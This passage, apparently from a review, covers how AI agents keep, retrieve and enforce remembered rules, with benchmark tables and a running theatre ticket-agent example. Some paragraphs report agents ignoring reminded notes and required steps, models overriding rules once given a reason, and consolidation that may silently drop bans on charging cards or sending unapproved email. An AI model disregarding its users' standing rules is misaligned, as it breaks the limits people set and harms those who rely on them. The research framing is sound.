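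| Benchmark | Success with Auto-Dreamer | Memory size | Success with the best rival | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 41.1% | 6,947 tokens | 34.1% | 80,918 tokens |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 60.2% | 10,954 tokens | 58.4% | 62,947 tokens |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 52.3% | 927 tokens | 52.0% | 890 tokens |

The gain in success is clear only on ScienceWorld, where the second model had trained. An untrained version of that model also kept the ScienceWorld memory short, at 5,700 tokens compared with 61,679 without consolidation. But agents using its memory succeeded on 31.4% of tasks, only slightly more than the 28.7% for agents with no memory. The rewriting procedure alone shrank the memory, but most of the improvement in success came from training.

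Merging can remove contradictions. One memory named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal, and merging replaced this with an instruction to compare the animals listed in the task. Merging can also remove details that matter. In a household task, an agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The trained model had replaced specific locations with general steps, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. Reflexion's note about the lamp on desk 1 had kept this kind of detail.

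A prohibition could disappear in the same way. Auto-Dreamer's reward depends on completed tasks, so if the prohibition never affects a task's score, training doesn't reward the model for writing it out again.

### When every entry has the same score

Automatic maintenance can also fail unnoticed. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they ran on Slack with nine colleagues for about a month. Two of its stores held observations about users and about Lita itself. These are not rules, but the upkeep would work the same way for rules. Each entry started with a confidence score of 0.3, and a matching observation should have raised it by 0.1. When a store was full, the program deleted the lowest-scoring entry.

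To find a match, the program split each entry at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as a single long word and never found a match. The scores of all 586 entries written to the two stores stayed at 0.3. Because the scores were all equal, the program deleted the oldest entry each time.

The program discarded 73.6% of its observations about users, and it discarded the most about the most active ones. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to it most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least. Participants still rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale, probably because a separate store of plain facts worked properly.

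A better matching test would have helped, though it is unclear how much. Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the 184 entries about Lita, using a language model to judge which were redundant. The model would have merged 47 of them, but only two entries would have reached 0.7, the score at which the program counted an entry as settled. When two people judged a sample using the same instructions, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. A simpler precaution is to log how many entries the program merges, rescores and deletes, since a month with no merges would have exposed the fault.

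### Finding a rule when it applies

Many systems keep every rule and load only those that seem relevant. The usual method is similarity search, which compares the embedding of a request with the embedding of each saved rule and loads the closest matches.

Similarity search tends to miss formatting rules because they rarely share a subject with the request. A question about how Saturday's show sold doesn't resemble "Write every price with two decimal places." The search also misses rules that depend on something the agent discovers partway through a job. If the developer asks for an update to the seating plan without mentioning that the seat map is wrong, a search at the start is unlikely to find the advice about the balcony file.

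*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that deals with both problems. A model turns users' corrections and the agent's own failed tool calls into short commands, and labels each one as format or content. Format rules load at the start of a session. For a content rule, the model finds the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. In later sessions, the program searches again between tool calls and adds the rule to the system prompt when the work so far resembles that point.

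The benchmark has 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. An agent receives corrections while working on one company, then has to apply them to another. The table gives average compliance for Claude Opus 4.7, as judged by GPT-4.

| What the agent received | Compliance | Tokens added per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | — |
| Facts saved by Mem0, a general memory system | 12% | 25 |
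| Similar excerpts from past sessions | 55% | 1,705 |
| Excerpts from a store that links related events | 70% | 1,651 |
| The same, plus rules drawn from the agent's own failures | 82% | 1,641 |
| Short commands, loaded when they apply | 95% | 159 |

The full system scored between 93% and 97% with five other models. Its advantage was especially large when a correction was old or surrounded by many others. In those scenarios, compliance was 21% with similar excerpts and 100% with the full system.

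Vahdat and Vaezipoor built both the systems and the benchmark. The last step in the table also changes several things at once, including rewriting corrections as commands and choosing when to deliver them, so the full system's score doesn't show how much the timing contributed. The comparison also lacks an agent that loads every command at the start. In a similar comparison on other tasks in *TellOnce*, selecting the relevant rules instead of loading them all reduced violations by only 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

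Adding a one-sentence reason to each command didn't help, and sometimes lowered compliance slightly. Vahdat and Vaezipoor suggest that the model weighed the reason and sometimes decided to override the rule. This is compatible with Chakrabarti's results, because his maintainers read the reasons but the model doing the task never saw them.

### Telling a bad rule from a misused one

A retrieved rule can still do harm because its wording is wrong or it doesn't suit the task. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, try to distinguish these cases. In their system, each rule belongs to one member of a team of agents and comes with conditions for using and avoiding it. After a task, the system tests a rule by rerunning the whole task twice, once with only that rule and once with no rules. If the rule lowered the score, a model checks whether the rule's conditions covered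 the situation.

If they didn't, the program can add a condition for when to avoid the rule, without changing its wording. If they did, the model looks for a specific defect, such as a missing step, and rewrites the rule. The new version has to score about as well as both the old rule and no rule, on the same task and up to three earlier ones. If every rewrite fails, the program stops using the rule.

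Under this system, the rule "Do not interrupt the developer with questions" could stay, with an exception for payment settings. That would be better than deleting it, since the developer did object to questions about fonts.

Hao and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and switched off two of its parts in turn.

| Version | Planning score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
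| No memory | 16.39 | 70.70 |
| Memory, with neither part | 25.36 | 78.80 |
| Conditions guide which rules the agents use | 26.31 | 79.50 |
| Program tests each rewrite before saving it | 27.40 | 80.20 |
| Both parts | 29.15 | 81.35 |

Both parts helped, but without them the system still kept most of its gain over having no memory. Across three ways of organising the team, the full system's average score was 0.5 to 4.3 points higher than the best rival's.

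The method works only for tasks that a program can repeat and score. The ticket agent, for example, can't email 300 people twice to find out whether a rule helped. The program also adds conditions for avoiding a rule but never removes them, so they accumulate within each rule as rules do in the list, and one overly broad condition can permanently keep a good rule out of use.

### Turning rules into checks

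An agent may not read a rule even when it is reminded of it at the right time. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Memory Reminds; Only Runtime Checks Enforce* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes logs kept by Victor Del Puerto, who runs a small engineering firm in Paraguay. His software reminded a coding agent of a relevant note 471 times, and the agent opened the note after at most 23.6% of those reminders.

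Del Puerto's alternative, described in *Functional Scars*, is to turn any correction he can state as a yes-or-no rule into code that runs when the agent is about to repeat the mistake. One check blocks a way of writing Python files from the command line that sometimes produced broken code. According to Pipeline Mag, such writes fell from 6.7% of the agent's commands to 0.8%, and the errors they caused fell from 47 to zero. But 92% of the commands the check blocked would have worked.

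The utility formula also applies to checks. Of 100 blocked commands, only eight would have failed. If the agent has to rewrite every blocked command, the check is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 12.5 times as bad as a rewrite. A small coding error probably isn't that bad, but a charge to a real card easily is. A check that blocks too much may therefore still be worthwhile for a core directive.

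The article also reports that a research system called TRACE cut violations from 100% to 2% on one benchmark. The study behind that report is *TellOnce*, whose main results are more modest. Its system sorts each correction into one of four groups:

- If a rule is simple and has no conditions or exceptions, a program can check it.
- If a rule needs interpretation, a language model checks it against evidence from the work.
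- If a rule is clear but has no reliable check, it stays in the list as advice.
- If a rule is ambiguous, the system leaves it inactive.

Before using a check, the system writes examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and the system activates the check only if every label matches the intended answer. The check can then block an action or send the work back for revision.

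Loading the relevant rules gave 54.0% compliance in the coding test, and adding checks raised it to 70.1%. In a second benchmark, which covered three models, checks reduced the share of exchanges that violated a preference by 15 to 16 percentage points, but 35% to 69% of exchanges still did. In travel planning, where agents already followed most rules, the improvement was under three points. Checks hardly changed how well agents did the tasks. Simulated users supplied the corrections in the second benchmark and in travel planning, and the coding test drew on one person's sessions.

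Checks are also narrow. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a scan that blocks fixed colour codes because they break an app's dark mode. Each of Meiklejohn's checks stopped one form of mistake, but the agent then made another. A requirement to confirm that a screenshot was attached was less effective, since the agent ignored it even after he strengthened the wording.

Many checks only search for patterns in commands, and commands show little about what a program does. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) gives the example of what a function should return when the item it looks up is missing. A test for that has to run the program on a case chosen to reveal the answer. For the ticket agent's price rule, a test could print a ticket priced at 12.5 and look for "12.50".

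Other rules need judgement, because no simple program can decide whether a seat map "looks wrong" or whether a question is important enough to interrupt the developer. *MemoSync* (2026) reviews the agent's behaviour afterwards, using a separate copy of the conversation to label each loaded memory as violated, influential, not applicable or without visible effect. The user can then make a violated rule mandatory for the next turn. The labels could also supply a rough value of f for the utility formula. However, the review can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

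### The ticket agent's list after each remedy

Suppose the theatre has bought its faster machine, and the developer tries each remedy separately on the original ten rules. The pruning method includes the time the developer spends on corrections in its calculations, and it does not remove the bans on charging cards and sending unapproved email.

| Remedy | The list afterwards | Problems that remain |
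|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Nine rules, without the balcony advice | The outdated test rule stays because it still saves a little time. The 150-word limit still conflicts with listing sixty changed files. |
| Consolidation | Eight rules. One now covers testing after edits and before releases, and another covers prices and times. | The merged rule still assumes that the full suite is slow. A later pass could drop a ban. |
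| Retrieval | Ten saved rules. The bans and formatting rules always load, and the balcony advice loads when a seat map looks wrong. | Outdated and conflicting rules still load whenever they apply, and the agent can ignore any of them. |
| Enforcement | Ten rules, eight of them with checks | On release day, one check requires the full test suite and another blocks it. No report on sixty files can pass both report checks. The rules about questions and seat maps still need judgement. |

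Enforcing rules in code makes conflicts between them worse, because an agent can follow one of two contradictory written rules loosely but can't pass two contradictory checks. The developer should therefore resolve conflicts before turning rules into code.

None of the four remedies reliably repairs the outdated test rule or the ban on questions. A precedence sentence like Xu and Wu's wouldn't fix the test rule either, because nothing in the code contradicts it. The agent could discover that the rule is outdated by timing one full test run. It would probably have to ask the developer to learn that the ban was meant only for questions about fonts, but its own rule forbids asking.
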